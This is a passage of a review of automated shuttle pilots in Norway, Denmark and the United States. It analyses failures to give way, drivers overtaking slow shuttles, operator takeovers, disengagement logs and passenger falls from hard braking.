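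The right turn poses a similar problem. Suppose a shuttle turns at 8 km/h while a cyclist ten metres behind rides straight on at 20 km/h. Nothing is close to the shuttle when the turn begins, but the gap closes at 12 km/h, or 3.3 metres per second, so the cyclist draws level about three seconds later. The difference in speed does not explain every case, because some of the cyclists the shuttles cut off were riding at the same speed as the shuttle, just behind its right-hand side. The researchers used no data from the vehicles, so they could not establish why the shuttles failed to react.

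A TØI team filmed the same turn again in 2020. De Ceunynck and colleagues report that the shuttle gave way to cyclists more often than before but frequently did so with a hard stop, and that none of the hard stops was necessary to prevent a crash. They suggest that the software had generally improved or that someone had adjusted its settings for this junction. Either way, the failures to give way and the unnecessary hard stops appear to be linked, because a more sensitive setting makes the shuttle stop for more cyclists who have priority and for more who pose no problem.

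A steward was on board throughout and could have braked whenever the shuttle failed to give way, but in many cases evidently did not, perhaps because speeds were low and the pedestrian had already decided to wait. A count of interventions omits these errors but includes unnecessary stops in the middle of a junction, because someone has to end them.

### Overtaking a slow shuttle

Drivers who catch up with a shuttle often want to pass it. In *Car interactions in AUTOBUS*, Johnsson analysed 3,288 shuttle passages in Oslo and Kongsberg in 2019 and found that motor vehicles overtook the shuttle in 294 of them, or 9 per cent. The share ranged from 2 to 21 per cent depending on the site and direction. These percentages include passages when no car was behind the shuttle, so they understate how often drivers overtake when they can. Pokorny and colleagues considered only drivers who had the opportunity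 to overtake at Vippetangen and found that 14 per cent did, although they had to cross a double yellow line.

Cyclists overtook far more often. At three of the waterfront sites, 64 to 77 per cent of the cyclists who came up behind a shuttle passed it on the left, and most of the rest passed on the right. When a shuttle stood at the cruise terminal stop, e-scooter riders were more likely than cyclists to pass on the right, where passengers get on and off.

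Overtaking also creates work for the operator, because a shuttle that brakes hard for a car or bicycle cutting in may not restart by itself. The shuttle's low speed makes a collision less serious, but it also leads others to overtake, which causes some of the stops that the operator has to resolve. In Ormøya, a residential area of Oslo, TØI tried to make overtaking safer with a sign inside the shuttles advising drivers to pass with care.

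Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*, looked more closely at why drivers overtake. They studied the Med City Mover, an EasyMile shuttle in the centre of Rochester, Minnesota, with a top speed of about 11 mph (18 km/h). Starting in May 2022, they observed it on 27 days, from the roadside and on board, and drove their own vehicle round the route for comparison. Drivers overtook the shuttle significantly more often than they overtook the researchers' vehicle on every part of the route. The shuttle was also more likely to have a queue behind it, which accounted for part of the extra overtaking at right turns.

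Unlike the shuttles in Oslo, this one gave way to pedestrians significantly more often than human drivers did. But drivers were also more likely to make a multiple-threat pass, which means passing a vehicle that has stopped at a crossing to let someone walk across. The stopped vehicle can hide the pedestrian and the passing driver from each other, so a shuttle that follows the rules at a crossing can still add to the danger there if drivers behind it overtake. Operators reported aggressive overtaking close to pedestrians and said they used hand gestures to manage other road users.

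Three experiments tested possible reasons. At the Minnesota State Fair, 85 visitors watched simulated drives behind either the shuttle or an ordinary passenger van and chose whether to pass. They chose to pass more often when the vehicle ahead was slower, and the type of vehicle made no difference. So drivers may react the same way to any slow vehicle, automated or not.

The other two experiments concerned the shuttle's signals. It flashed its hazard lights when it stopped for pedestrians, and people at the fair often thought it was loading or unloading. An online survey of 242 people found similar confusion. In a driving simulator with 46 participants, drivers were almost twice as likely to stop and wait when a rear screen showed text and a pedestrian symbol as when the hazard lights flashed. They were also almost 40 per cent less likely to make a multiple-threat pass. The shuttle used its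 hazard lights during manual takeovers, so an operator who took control to let someone cross may have misled the drivers behind.

Morris and colleagues recommend better signals and a speed closer to that of the surrounding traffic. Improving the signals would be easier. A faster shuttle would tempt fewer drivers to overtake, but an unnecessary hard stop would be more dangerous for its passengers.

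### Do people exploit a vehicle that always stops?

Drivers may overtake a shuttle simply because they are impatient. Some researchers also predict that people will learn that automated vehicles always stop, and will therefore no longer give way to them. The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in 2018 using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction on shuttles in Oslo and Kongsberg in *“Game over” for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*.

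Bjørnskau and colleagues describe two road users on crossing paths, each of whom can go or yield. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the game called Chicken, each road user would rather both yield than yield alone, because yielding alone means backing down. In the game called Leader, each would rather yield alone, because when both yield they lose time and have to start again. Bjørnskau and colleagues think most road users have Leader preferences.

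| Your choice | Leader: other yields | Leader: other goes | Chicken: other yields | Chicken: other goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Yield | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In both games, the best choice is to go if the other person is certain to yield, and to yield if the other person is certain to go. Human drivers are rarely certain what the other will do. But if a shuttle always stops, other people know they can go first. In the extreme case, so many people do this that the shuttle can no longer run a service.

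The argument depends on how certain people are that the shuttle will yield. The ranks in the Leader game only put the outcomes in order, so calculating the certainty needed requires actual values. Suppose 4, 3 and 2 are those values and a collision is worth −100. If the shuttle yields with probability *p*, going is worth 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, and yielding is worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Going is better only if *p* is greater than 103/105, or about 98 per cent. The value of −100 is arbitrary, but with any severe penalty, people gain from exploiting a shuttle only if they are almost sure that it will stop.

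Bjørnskau and colleagues expected people to be careful at first and to start taking advantage of the shuttle after two or three months. They thought people might later become considerate again because they were reluctant to bully a weak road user. To find out, they interviewed pedestrians and cyclists in the street once before each service began and three times afterwards, with 516 respondents in Kongsberg and 549 in Oslo. Only those who met the shuttle more than once a month answered questions about how they behaved towards it.

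Most respondents said that they gave way to the shuttle and that people should not force it to stop. Oslo cyclists became less considerate over time, but Kongsberg pedestrians did not. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), the cyclists' average rating of how often they yielded fell from 6.65 in June 2019 to 4.31 in September. The share who said they never yielded rose from 3 to 30 per cent. They also agreed more with the statement that they crossed in front of the shuttle because they knew it would stop, though the average rose only from 2.2 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale.

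This supports the theory only weakly. The June figures come from only 32 cyclists and the September figures from 94, and the researchers did not follow the same group over time. Many of the other comparisons showed no significant change, and one significant change among Kongsberg pedestrians went the other way. The answers are also self-reported, and some respondents in Kongsberg, which sees itself as a technology town, told an interviewer that it was not acceptable there to be negative about such trials.

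The videos of the Oslo shuttles show very little bullying. De Ceunynck and colleagues had coders mark any ignorant or aggressive behaviour by pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders, such as stepping out in front of a shuttle on purpose. They found 21 cases among well over a thousand encounters. One e-scooter rider circled the vehicle, and some cyclists rode straight at it and swerved late. In areas shared with pedestrians, more than 90 per cent of pedestrians who met a shuttle head-on moved aside. The shuttle still slowed or stopped in about 40 per cent of these encounters, often because the pedestrian reacted late.

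The operator also described a cyclist who, for some time, rode close past the shuttle almost every day to make it stop. This happened outside the filming periods. One such person can cause an operator daily trouble without affecting the statistics.

The survey and the videos conflict less than they seem to. A cyclist who no longer slows down for the shuttle would report yielding less, but a video coder would not mark that as aggression. The theory also applies only to shuttles that reliably stop, and the Oslo shuttles did not. Between 15 and 25 per cent of respondents were unsure that the shuttle would stop for them, and this share did not fall with experience. With the example values above, even a small doubt makes waiting the better choice.

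The theory may also be wrong about what people want. A pedestrian on a wide quay can easily avoid the shuttle by changing direction slightly, but a driver who gives way at a junction loses time, so the theory should fit drivers better. The evidence on drivers is mixed. Johnsson measured how close in time a vehicle had to be before a driver arriving at a junction gave way to it. The average threshold was 6.1 seconds for the shuttle and 3.3 seconds for ordinary vehicles, and drivers did not become more aggressive over the months.

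This may reflect drivers judging by distance rather than showing the shuttle extra consideration. The distances are similar, since a shuttle at 15 km/h covers about 25 metres in 6.1 seconds and a car at 30 km/h covers about 27 metres in 3.3 seconds.

Drivers in Ski behaved more as the theory predicts. At junctions where traffic from the right has priority, they failed to give way to the automated van in half of the relevant situations. Pokorny thinks they were probably taking advantage of its slow, strict driving. The proportion comes from at most 46 encounters with vehicles at such junctions, and his figures do not include how often the same drivers gave way to ordinary cars. Bjørnskau and colleagues cite a later TØI analysis of a Norwegian pilot that found drivers yielded less often to automated vehicles than to ordinary ones.

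If the theory is right about drivers, better software could make the problem worse. Bjørnskau and colleagues point out that the more reliably shuttles stop, the more attractive it becomes to take advantage of them. Operators can counter this because other drivers can no longer count on the vehicle to stop when a person is in control.

### The Ski pilot and overrides in advance

The Ski pilot also tested whether a different kind of vehicle would do better. Ruter's *Snart inngår selvkjørende personbiler i kollektivtilbudet i Ski* (2020) announced a Toyota Proace Verso, an ordinary passenger van, with self-driving software from the Finnish company Sensible 4. Two of these vans ran for ten months in and around the residential area of Hebekk, on routes of 3.1 and 4.7 kilometres. They carried four to seven passengers. On roads with limits of 30 and 40 km/h, they drove at up to 30 km/h, much faster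 than the shuttles in Oslo.

Ruter's *Summary of operations in Ski* reports that the shuttles ran successfully in winter and on roads with a 40 km/h limit. It lists another aim, running without an operator on board, as "Not accomplished". The main difficulties were pandemic restrictions, supplier delays and frequent downtime.

The vans in Ski completed 5,785 rounds of 3.5 kilometres but carried only 573 passengers, about one for every ten rounds. Operators were therefore alone in the van most of the time. They switched to manual driving 4.5 times per round on average, or once every 780 metres, which adds up to about 26,000 switches over the whole pilot.

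The DLR observers in Lauenburg counted an intervention about every 270 metres, but their count included clearances, so the vans in Ski were not necessarily three times as capable. A converted van presumably also keeps its steering wheel and pedals, which make taking over much easier than a joystick does, so operators may do it more readily.

Ruter also gives the figure "10 690 auto" without a unit. Kilometres seems more likely than minutes, but the figure is too ambiguous to serve as evidence of how much of the driving was automated. If it means kilometres, the vans drove themselves for about 53 per cent of the roughly 20,250 kilometres in the 5,785 rounds. If it means minutes, they drove themselves for less than two minutes per round, enough for about 900 metres at top speed. It cannot mean rounds, because there were too few, or hours, because two vans running eight hours a day for ten months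 would total fewer than 5,000.

TØI filmed the van at five locations, which it chose partly from operators' reports of where problems occurred. From the 956 passages, Pokorny selected 193 clips in which the van met another road user or behaved oddly. He judged its reaction inadequate in 40 of them, usually because it stopped too hard, too early, too late or for no good reason.

| Road layout | Clips | Clips with a pedestrian | Inadequate reactions |
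|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch between junctions | 67 | 37 | 7 (10%) |
| T-junction, priority to the right | 54 | 14 | 16 (30%) |
| Four-arm junction, priority to the right | 25 | 4 | 9 (36%) |
| T-junction with give-way sign | 47 | 3 | 8 (17%) |

The van did worst at junctions where vehicles must yield to traffic from the right. Driving through these junctions requires predicting whether other drivers will yield, and in Ski many did not. The van did best between junctions, even though most of the pedestrians were there and operators had named pedestrians as their main problem.

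The low share of inadequate reactions may reflect the operators' skill as much as the software's performance. Many people in Hebekk, including children, walked on the road, and operators took over as soon as they saw a pedestrian ahead. Once they had done so, the software could not make the error that TØI was looking for.

The switch count also suggests that much of the manual driving was preventive or planned. The 40 inadequate reactions amount to about 4 per cent of the filmed passages. Even if a round had twenty places as difficult as those TØI filmed, the van would have reacted inadequately less than once per round, yet operators switched to manual 4.5 times. Some of these switches were probably routine. Holo logged manual actions by hand in July 2021 and on six full shifts in the autumn, and *Human Actions Tracking* (Fridberg, 2022) separates planned manual actions from the rest.

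A proactive override is usually good for the service. It spares passengers a hard stop and makes a rear-end collision less likely. But it also makes the switch count harder to interpret, because the count does not separate these overrides from actual failures.

Frequent switching between manual and automated driving can also mislead other people on the road. Pokorny and colleagues warn that people who meet a shuttle often form expectations about how it drives and can misjudge which mode it is in. A Hebekk resident who had seen the van pass pedestrians smoothly several times while the operator was driving would have had no reason to expect it to brake hard for the next one under automation.

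## Deployments in the United States: which roads and situations stopped the vehicle

In Merrifield, a suburb of Washington, D.C., in Fairfax County, Virginia, researchers put cameras on the shuttle and received the manufacturer's list of disengagements, so they could look up what was on the road each time the shuttle stopped. TØI's researchers in Oslo used roadside cameras and had no record of when an operator took over.

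### A route chosen for its passengers

*Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area* (Hong, Klauer and colleagues, 2022) assesses a third-generation EZ10, the same model that ran in Bergedorf. The shuttle linked a metro station with a shopping and residential district. The route was about a mile long, according to WTOP's *Northern Virginia’s 1st self-driving shuttle starts testing on Fairfax Co. streets* (2020). The roads had two to four lanes and a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h). The shuttle passed several junctions with stop signs and two with traffic lights, one of them on the busy US Route 29.

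The assessment covers October 2020 to May 2021, when the shuttle was due to run four hours a day from Monday to Thursday, or about 480 hours over 30 weeks. It probably ran much less. FFXnow's *Merrifield self-driving shuttle’s low ridership linked to glitches, Covid* (2022) reports that the shuttle was out of service half the time between its launch and February 2022. County staff gave hardware and software maintenance as the main reason (57 per cent), followed by testing (24 per cent) and bad weather (19 per cent). By June 2023, when the pilot was about to end, the shuttle had provided 356 trips in nearly three years, according to FFXnow's *Merrifield’s self-driving shuttle will transport its final riders this month* (2023).

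EasyMile advertised the vehicle as capable of Level 4 in certain operational design domains. The project partners picked a route that met a real transport need, with heavier traffic and more complex driving than a typical EZ10 route. Hong and colleagues therefore expected situations the automation could not handle and planned to run the shuttle at Level 2, under constant supervision. They conclude that the vehicle was not yet operating at Level 4 on moderately complex routes.

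The operating conditions that Hong and colleagues quote from the user guide cover weather, temperature, slope and load, but not traffic. EasyMile could fairly say that it never claimed Level 4 for a route like this one, but a transport authority would still have no way to tell which routes the claim does cover. The guide was also optimistic about rain. It allowed operation in heavy rain, with a warning that rain might stop the vehicle, while county staff said the shuttle could not run in moderate to heavy precipitation.

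### What the Merrifield log recorded

EasyMile sent the researchers a monthly report with the time of each disengagement. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had fitted the shuttle with five cameras, a satellite receiver and motion sensors, and trained coders watched the video around each reported event. They distinguished three kinds:

- Emergency stop: the automation braked hard to a standstill, at about 0.3 g (0.3 times the acceleration of gravity). Coders called the stop valid if they could see an obstacle or threat, and invalid if they could not.
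- Soft stop: the operator brought the shuttle to a gentle halt, at about 0.05 g.
- Circumvention: the operator drove round an obstacle by hand, usually after an emergency stop or a soft stop.

The team counted 148 emergency stops, 449 soft stops and 189 circumventions. Most circumventions followed a stop, so adding the three figures would count many incidents twice. If every circumvention followed a different stop, about a third of the 597 stops ended with the operator driving.

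Operators therefore initiated three out of four stops. Hong and colleagues explain that operators learned which situations were likely to cause an emergency stop and stopped the shuttle gently beforehand. A vehicle travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h) stops in about 2 metres if it brakes at 0.3 g but needs about 13 metres at 0.05 g, so the operator has to decide while the obstacle is still too far away for the automation to react.

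Over the seven months, soft stops and circumventions per mile appeared to increase, while emergency stops appeared to decrease. Hong and colleagues cite a similar rise in interventions in Ann Arbor, where operators often intervened for passengers' comfort. The pattern fits the proactive overrides in Ski, but the Merrifield data also include emergency stops, which became rarer. Other conditions may also have changed, such as traffic as the pandemic went on.

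### Causes and road features

The most frequent reasons for stopping or going around an obstacle were oncoming traffic, parked vehicles and pedestrians. The coders also put many events under "other" or "unknown". They suspected that changing foliage, sensor malfunctions or system defects caused some of the unexplained stops. EasyMile planned an upgrade to reduce unnecessary emergency stops, but did not install it in time for the team to assess it.

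The coders chose causes from a list of things they could see on the video, so loss of satellite signal is not among the causes. They did not code gradients either. To compare road types, the team divided the route into 54 sections and calculated event rates for each type.

| Road feature | What happened more often there |
|---|---|
| Four-way junction with stop signs | Soft stops, circumventions, safety-critical events |
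| T-junction | Valid emergency stops |
| Three-lane road with a shared turning lane in the middle | Soft stops, valid emergency stops, safety-critical events |
| No clear lane markings | Soft stops, circumventions |
| Clear lane markings | Valid emergency stops |
| Left-turn lane | Soft stops, circumventions |
| Right-turn lane | Valid emergency stops, safety-critical events |
| Residential area, open area or curve | Soft stops, circumventions |

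The team found 41 safety-critical events, defined as crashes, near-crashes or less urgent conflicts that still called for evasive action. None was a crash. On the three-lane roads, drivers overtook the slow shuttle, sometimes into oncoming traffic, and cut in ahead of it.

These differences are weaker evidence than they look. Only two of the 54 sections were four-way junctions with stop signs, and one of those also lacked clear markings, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the junction from that of the unclear markings. There were 41 safety-critical events in total, so a few incidents at one place could put a road type at the top of the ranking. Hong and colleagues report only descriptive statistics and warn that traffic was unusual during the pandemic.

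The operators' choices also affect the rates. Hong and colleagues suggest that valid emergency stops were more common on clearly marked roads because operators did not trust the automation on unmarked roads and intervened first, as operators in Ski did when they saw pedestrians. For turns, they suggest that operators may have paid less attention when turning right, which is easier. The table therefore reflects operators' expectations as well as the shuttle's actual difficulties.

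The two junctions with traffic lights caused less trouble than the team had predicted. Both sent their signal status to the shuttle by radio, and the shuttle could request up to 15 extra seconds of green. The team matched the signal data with the shuttle's position and found 66 occasions, none safety-critical, when the shuttle was still inside one of these junctions on yellow or red. A list of disengagements alone would probably have missed most of them.

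The shuttle also averaged only about 6 to 8 mph, below the intended operating speed, which the assessment gives as 12 mph in some places and 14 mph in others. The average did not change significantly when the team excluded the logged events, so the low speed was mostly due to how the shuttle drove between them.

### The North Carolina log

North Carolina's transport department tested EasyMile's EZ10 and a Navya shuttle in a programme called CASSI (Connected Autonomous Shuttle Supporting Innovation). *CASSI Program Development* (Searcy and Good, 2025) summarises four pilots between 2020 and 2023, at two universities, a national memorial and a town park. Federal permission limited the shuttles to an approved route and a top speed of 12 mph. Because of technical problems and long delays with an EZ10, the department cancelled a planned pilot and, in October 2022, its contract with EasyMile. It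 then turned to Beep, a Florida company that operated the Navya.

Searcy and Good conclude that the technology was not ready for wider use. They report frequent service interruptions and say that neither model could steer around an obstacle by itself. The EZ10s in Bergedorf could pass some obstacles inside a predefined area, so this limit may be partly due to how the vehicles were set up in North Carolina. The National Park Service also reports a significant number of disengagements and service suspensions in two pilot projects whose shuttles made more than 3,300 trips.

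The most detailed log of disengagements comes from the last CASSI pilot, on the Charlotte campus, where the Navya ran a 2.2-mile route in the second half of 2023. Beep recorded the place and cause of each one, and Golchin and colleagues analysed the records.

| Cause | Disengagements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with traffic lights | 119 | 44.6% |
| Other road users, such as a vehicle detected as an obstacle | 49 | 18.4% |
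| Vegetation | 24 | 9.0% |
| Loss of satellite or mobile signal | 21 | 7.9% |
| Blocked stop | 18 | 6.7% |
| Other obstacle in the path | 13 | 4.9% |
| Fault or error code | 9 | 3.4% |
| Object in a priority zone | 9 | 3.4% |
| All other causes, including weather | 5 | 1.9% |

The disengagements listed by cause add up to 267, although Golchin and colleagues give the total as 244. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it also fits their counts for individual parts of the route. The number of trips is less certain. They report 825 trips and 565 passengers, and say that 64 trips carried nobody, but the other 761 trips must have carried at least 761 passengers. The figures would make sense if swapped, with 565 trips and 825 passengers. The shuttle covered about 1,240 miles if it made 565 trips, or 1,815 miles if it made 825, which means one logged disengagement every five to seven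 miles.

That would be far less often than in Ski, but the log probably leaves out many takeovers. The shuttle drove itself for roughly 90 per cent of the time in most months. At an average of 6 mph, the remaining 10 per cent comes to about 20 to 30 hours of manual driving, or five to seven minutes for each logged disengagement, which is much longer than it takes to get round a parked car. Some operators did drive on to the next safe stop, and the manual time may include trips to the charger. But Golchin and colleagues also removed records more than 50 feet from the route, and kept signal losses only if they occurred at junctions. The 21 signal losses are therefore a minimum, and the filter exaggerates their concentration at junctions.

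The shuttles in Merrifield and Charlotte both averaged well below their 12 mph limit, with Charlotte's averaging about 6 mph. Operators in both places often had to deal with vehicles in or near the path. Vegetation was a recorded cause in Charlotte and a suspected one in Merrifield. In many entries in both logs, the operator acted before the automation failed.

The Charlotte and Merrifield results differ most at traffic lights. In Charlotte, the shuttle had trouble keeping its radio link with the signals, and operators drove through by hand. In Merrifield, the link and the extra green time seem to have worked well enough for operators to leave the automation on. The logs also cover different events, because the Merrifield data include hard stops after which the operator did not have to drive.

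Charlotte's shuttle ran for 76 per cent of its scheduled hours in August and 96 per cent in December, even though the median share of automated driving fell from about 95 per cent in July to 85 per cent in December. Much of the improvement probably came from fewer service suspensions, most of which resulted from technical faults such as signal loss and low batteries. But operators also kept the shuttle moving by driving it more themselves.

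### Who controls the record

*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week trial in Detroit, early in the pandemic, in which a shuttle service carried older and disabled people between two residential communities and a medical centre. The manufacturer refused to disclose its operating data, so the researchers relied on what four operators had seen.

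The operators gradually learned when the shuttle tended to fail and took manual control beforehand. For example, the lidar registered steam from manholes as a solid object, and the shuttle sometimes accelerated and braked repeatedly until the operator drove it through. At some four-way junctions, the lidar could not match enough features to its map, so the operator had to drive. At others, the shuttle stopped correctly but could not assess cross traffic, so the operator decided when it should start again.

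The operators also saw the shuttle make mistakes in detecting obstacles and planning its path. It once braked for a traffic cone that had fallen over, then drove on and crushed it, apparently because the cone was now in a blind spot. After manual driving, it sometimes calculated a wrong path back to its route. In the worst case, it swerved nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator off his seat.

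These accounts show that a failure can happen and how an operator dealt with it, but not how often it happened per mile or whether steam was a bigger problem than signal loss. Operators remember a violent swerve better than a routine takeover. They also see the braking but usually not the sensor reading that triggered it, so only the manufacturer could check whether the cone really was in a blind spot.

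In Merrifield, camera footage let the researchers judge for themselves whether there was an obstacle, but they relied on EasyMile's reports to find most of the events. They also had no data from the automation on why it had stopped, so many causes remained unknown. The public dataset *CASSI at UNC Charlotte Disengagement* lists every disengagement and its cause as reported by Beep, the company that ran the service. Anyone can recount the entries, but without video, outsiders cannot check whether a stop that Beep attributed to vegetation had another cause.

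This problem remains even when reporting is mandatory. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report their disengagements. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), which concerns automated driving systems in general, describes using a language model to sort these reports by cause. The leading causes included wrong predictions of what other road users would do and inaccurate object detection, neither of which a camera on the vehicle could reliably identify. The model worked from the testers' own descriptions, so the results depend on how candid and precise the testers were.

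To explain a stop, an outside team would need video of the road, the automation's data and the operator's inputs from the same moment. With all three, it could also look for errors that caused no disengagement. Withholding the data also has a practical drawback. Hong and colleagues found that neither EasyMile nor Transdev, which operated the shuttle, had set up a way to feed the operators' experience back into the software. The operators knew where the shuttle would stop, and the developers could have used that knowledge.

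### From a branch to manual driving

Even minor plant growth at the roadside can create work for the operator. If a branch on a campus road grows into the shuttle's safety zone, the lidar registers a group of points a few metres ahead, but the software cannot determine from their position that the object is soft and would bend.

The software brakes for a branch in the shuttle's path. If the branch appears late, for example because the wind moves it, the shuttle makes an emergency stop. The shuttle then remains stopped because the branch, unlike a pedestrian, does not move out of the way after a few seconds.

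If a branch stops the shuttle and then swings out of the way, the operator may only need to clear the shuttle to continue. Otherwise the operator drives around the branch manually, as they would a parked van. In Detroit, an operator had to bring the shuttle within three metres of its programmed route and within 10 degrees of the right direction before returning control to the automation. If the shuttle had lost its position and the operator did not notice, switching back could cause a sharp turn or another emergency stop.

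On the next lap, the operator remembers the branch and slows down or takes over before the shuttle reaches it, so the log contains a manual disengagement instead of an emergency stop. This happens on every lap until someone cuts the branch. In Merrifield, a coder who watched the first stop might have seen only an empty road and marked the stop invalid.

### Changing the road or improving the vehicle

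In August, the Charlotte campus trimmed overgrown branches along the whole route, and Golchin and colleagues report that disengagements due to vegetation fell significantly afterwards. Trimming may not explain the whole decrease, because plants also grow more slowly and lose their leaves in autumn. Trimming is cheap but has to be repeated every year, and vegetation caused only 9 per cent of disengagements over the whole pilot.

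Connected traffic signals could have a larger effect, since nearly half of Charlotte's disengagements happened at junctions with lights. They can also allow for the shuttle's low speed, which better obstacle detection would not do. Crossing a 40-metre junction takes about 11 seconds at 8 mph and less than 4 at 25 mph, so a green light timed for cars can end while the shuttle is still in the middle. Extra green time prevents this but makes other traffic wait. The radio link must also be reliable, or operators will keep driving through junctions by hand, as they did in Charlotte.

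Parking bans deal with one of the main causes in Merrifield, but only if drivers obey them. Delivery drivers who double-park are usually breaking a rule already, so a ban will not stop them. Even with a ban, operators in Merrifield would still have had to deal with oncoming cars and pedestrians. The German towns of Wusterhausen and Lauenburg had to rearrange parking before their shuttles could run.

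A dedicated lane would remove more of these conflicts. Searcy and Good think it might have reduced disengagements and improved performance in North Carolina, although none of the pilots tested this. Hong and colleagues also recommend a separate right of way, along with low traffic, clear markings, trimmed vegetation and few turns at junctions without traffic lights. They advise against routes with many bus passengers because the shuttle is small and slow. Few useful routes meet all these conditions. The Merrifield route, which the partners chose to meet a real need, would not meet several of them. A city that has to build a lane for a 12-seat shuttle could also consider whether an ordinary bus would make better use of it.

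Improving the vehicle would help on every route, but passing a parked van takes more than new steering software. Zhong and colleagues explain that the Detroit shuttle did not plan paths in real time and that its sensors had a limited range. If the shuttle needs 20 metres of the opposite lane to get round the van at 8 mph, the manoeuvre takes about 5.6 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 25 mph travels about 62 metres. The lane must therefore be clear for more than 80 metres before the shuttle pulls out. The shuttle needs sensors that can detect cars that far past the van, and software that can predict what an approaching driver will do.

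A campus can trim its trees and a county can paint lines, but both depend on the manufacturer to change the shuttle's software. In Merrifield, the researchers were still waiting for EasyMile's upgrade when their assessment ended. Changes to the road are therefore attractive to the organisations that run pilots, even where the vehicle is the main problem.

Road changes are worth making where the cause of a stop is fixed, such as a hedge, a faded line or a set of traffic lights. They help much less with people and vehicles that move unpredictably, so a shuttle would still need an operator even on a perfectly maintained street. North Carolina's programme now expects to test automation in conventional vehicles, including full-size buses and vans.

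## Aalborg and Columbus: hard braking and its effect on passengers

A hard stop delays the shuttle, makes work for the operator, and can throw passengers to the floor. In Aalborg, in northern Denmark, operators recorded passengers' falls in their logbooks for more than a year. In Columbus, Ohio, one passenger's fall led the federal regulator to stop EasyMile's shuttles from carrying passengers anywhere in the United States.

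### A shuttle on a path for cyclists and pedestrians

The Aalborg trial, Smartbus, was Denmark's first with driverless vehicles. From March 2020 to November 2021, two shuttles ran on a 2.1-kilometre route, mostly along Astrupstien, a path through the suburb of Aalborg East. Only pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders had used the path before. The municipality widened it so that shuttles and cyclists could share an asphalt lane next to a pavement. The shuttles followed a virtual rail at up to 18 km/h and averaged 8.6 km/h. They braked at once for any object within three metres of the front or 30 centimetres of the side.

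*A qualitative study of a trial with driverless shuttles in Aalborg East* (Lanng, Villadsen and colleagues, 2022) combined ten methods. The researchers observed the path on ten days, some before the service began, and spoke briefly with 142 people there. They also held workshops with schoolchildren and interviewed two operators on board. The operators worked for Holo, which also ran shuttles in Oslo, and filled in a logbook after each shift. The researchers had the entries from March 2020 to May 2021, though the pandemic stopped the service for five of those months.

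This material is better evidence of what people experienced than of how often they experienced it, because operators chose what to write down and the logs don't cover the last six months of the trial. Most of the people on the path did not use the shuttle. Of the 107 people interviewed after the service resumed, 44 had ridden it several times, and more than half of those were children.

### When operators drove or held the shuttle back

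According to the logs, operators drove manually mostly to bring the shuttle right up to a stop. All ten stops were on the west side of the path, so a northbound shuttle had to cross to the left and stand facing oncoming cyclists. The operator had to approve each of these turns. Some cyclists tried to slip between the shuttle and the platform, which triggered hard braking.

Operators often kept the shuttle at a stop until cyclists had passed, to avoid confusion and hard braking. They also drove by hand on days when the automation braked a lot. One operator compared the shuttle to a teenager with "bad days". Driving by hand then spares passengers the jolts, even if the operator does it mainly for another reason. Operators in Merrifield also stopped the shuttle gently before the automation could make an emergency stop.

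Sometimes operators braked because they doubted the shuttle would stop in time for a child or cyclist, and nobody can know whether it would have. Lanng and colleagues conclude that the shuttles did not noticeably increase the risk to people on the path, which they attribute to the low speed, the attentive operators and the consistent automatic braking. All three were present throughout, so the trial cannot show how safe the path would have been without an operator.

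### Falls and frights

The logs record 41 braking episodes, in which 27 passengers, 14 of them children, fell or came out of their seats, and operators fell 14 times. Because the passenger and operator figures add up to 41, each episode is probably one person's fall, which would mean the count leaves out hard stops in which everyone stayed in place. If so, operators had about a third of the falls, and somebody fell about once a week while the service was running.

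That is a high number for shuttles that carried at most two to four passengers at a time because of the pandemic. One adult went to hospital after a fall, and some children hit their heads. Operators had to stand to see the traffic properly, and several reported wrist or shoulder injuries. Some twisted an arm because they were holding a handle when the shuttle stopped.

A girl of about seven said the braking scared her. One woman had not yet taken her children on board, partly because she had heard that small children fell. She tried the shuttle during the interview and found it not nearly as bad as she had expected. Other passengers said they had got used to the braking, but some asked for seat belts.

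Lanng and colleagues found falls on automated shuttles mentioned in press reports but not in other studies. The studies may have missed some falls, because a survey of passengers' attitudes can easily overlook a fall that an operator's logbook would record.

### Why leaves, snow and birds stop a shuttle

Many of the hard stops in Aalborg were for things a human driver would not have braked for. Operators blamed rain, leaves and birds, and after New Year's Eve they had trouble with fireworks debris and broken glass on the path. The bushes also needed trimming, as they did on the Charlotte campus. The shuttle braked much more often on some days than on others.

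As with an overhanging branch, the software cannot tell from a few lidar points that a falling leaf is harmless. It could check whether the next few scans still detect the object, but the shuttle keeps moving in the meantime. If the sensor scans ten times a second and the software brakes only after three consecutive detections, the delay is at least 0.2 seconds. At 18 km/h, the shuttle covers a metre in that time, a third of the three-metre zone in Aalborg. The software would then ignore a bird that crosses the zone in a tenth of a second, but it would still brake for a leaf that takes a second to drift down.

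Snow is harder to filter out because in heavy snowfall there is always a flake somewhere in the zone, and a bank of cleared snow beside the path is a solid object. The Aalborg shuttles could not drive in heavy snowfall and did not have permission to run with snow on the ground. The municipality gave Astrupstien first priority for snow clearance, but the service still had problems in the winter of 2020–2021, which one resident pointed out was when people needed it most.

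More than one make of shuttle has this problem. In *Lessons learned from setting up a demonstration site with autonomous shuttle operation*, Anund, Ludovic and colleagues (2022) pooled the experience of operating teams in Brussels, Linköping and Turin, which between them used shuttles from EasyMile, Navya and the American company Local Motors. They list snow, dust, rain, leaves and birds among the things that shuttles need to handle more smoothly. Falling leaves also caused sudden braking in trials in Tallinn, Estonia, reported in February 2026.

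Anund and colleagues advise against adapting roads so that shuttles can run in automated mode, and want manufacturers to make vehicles that cope with existing streets. This is sound advice for false braking, because although a town can cut back a hedge, it can do nothing about birds and very little about falling leaves.

### People who know that the shuttle will stop

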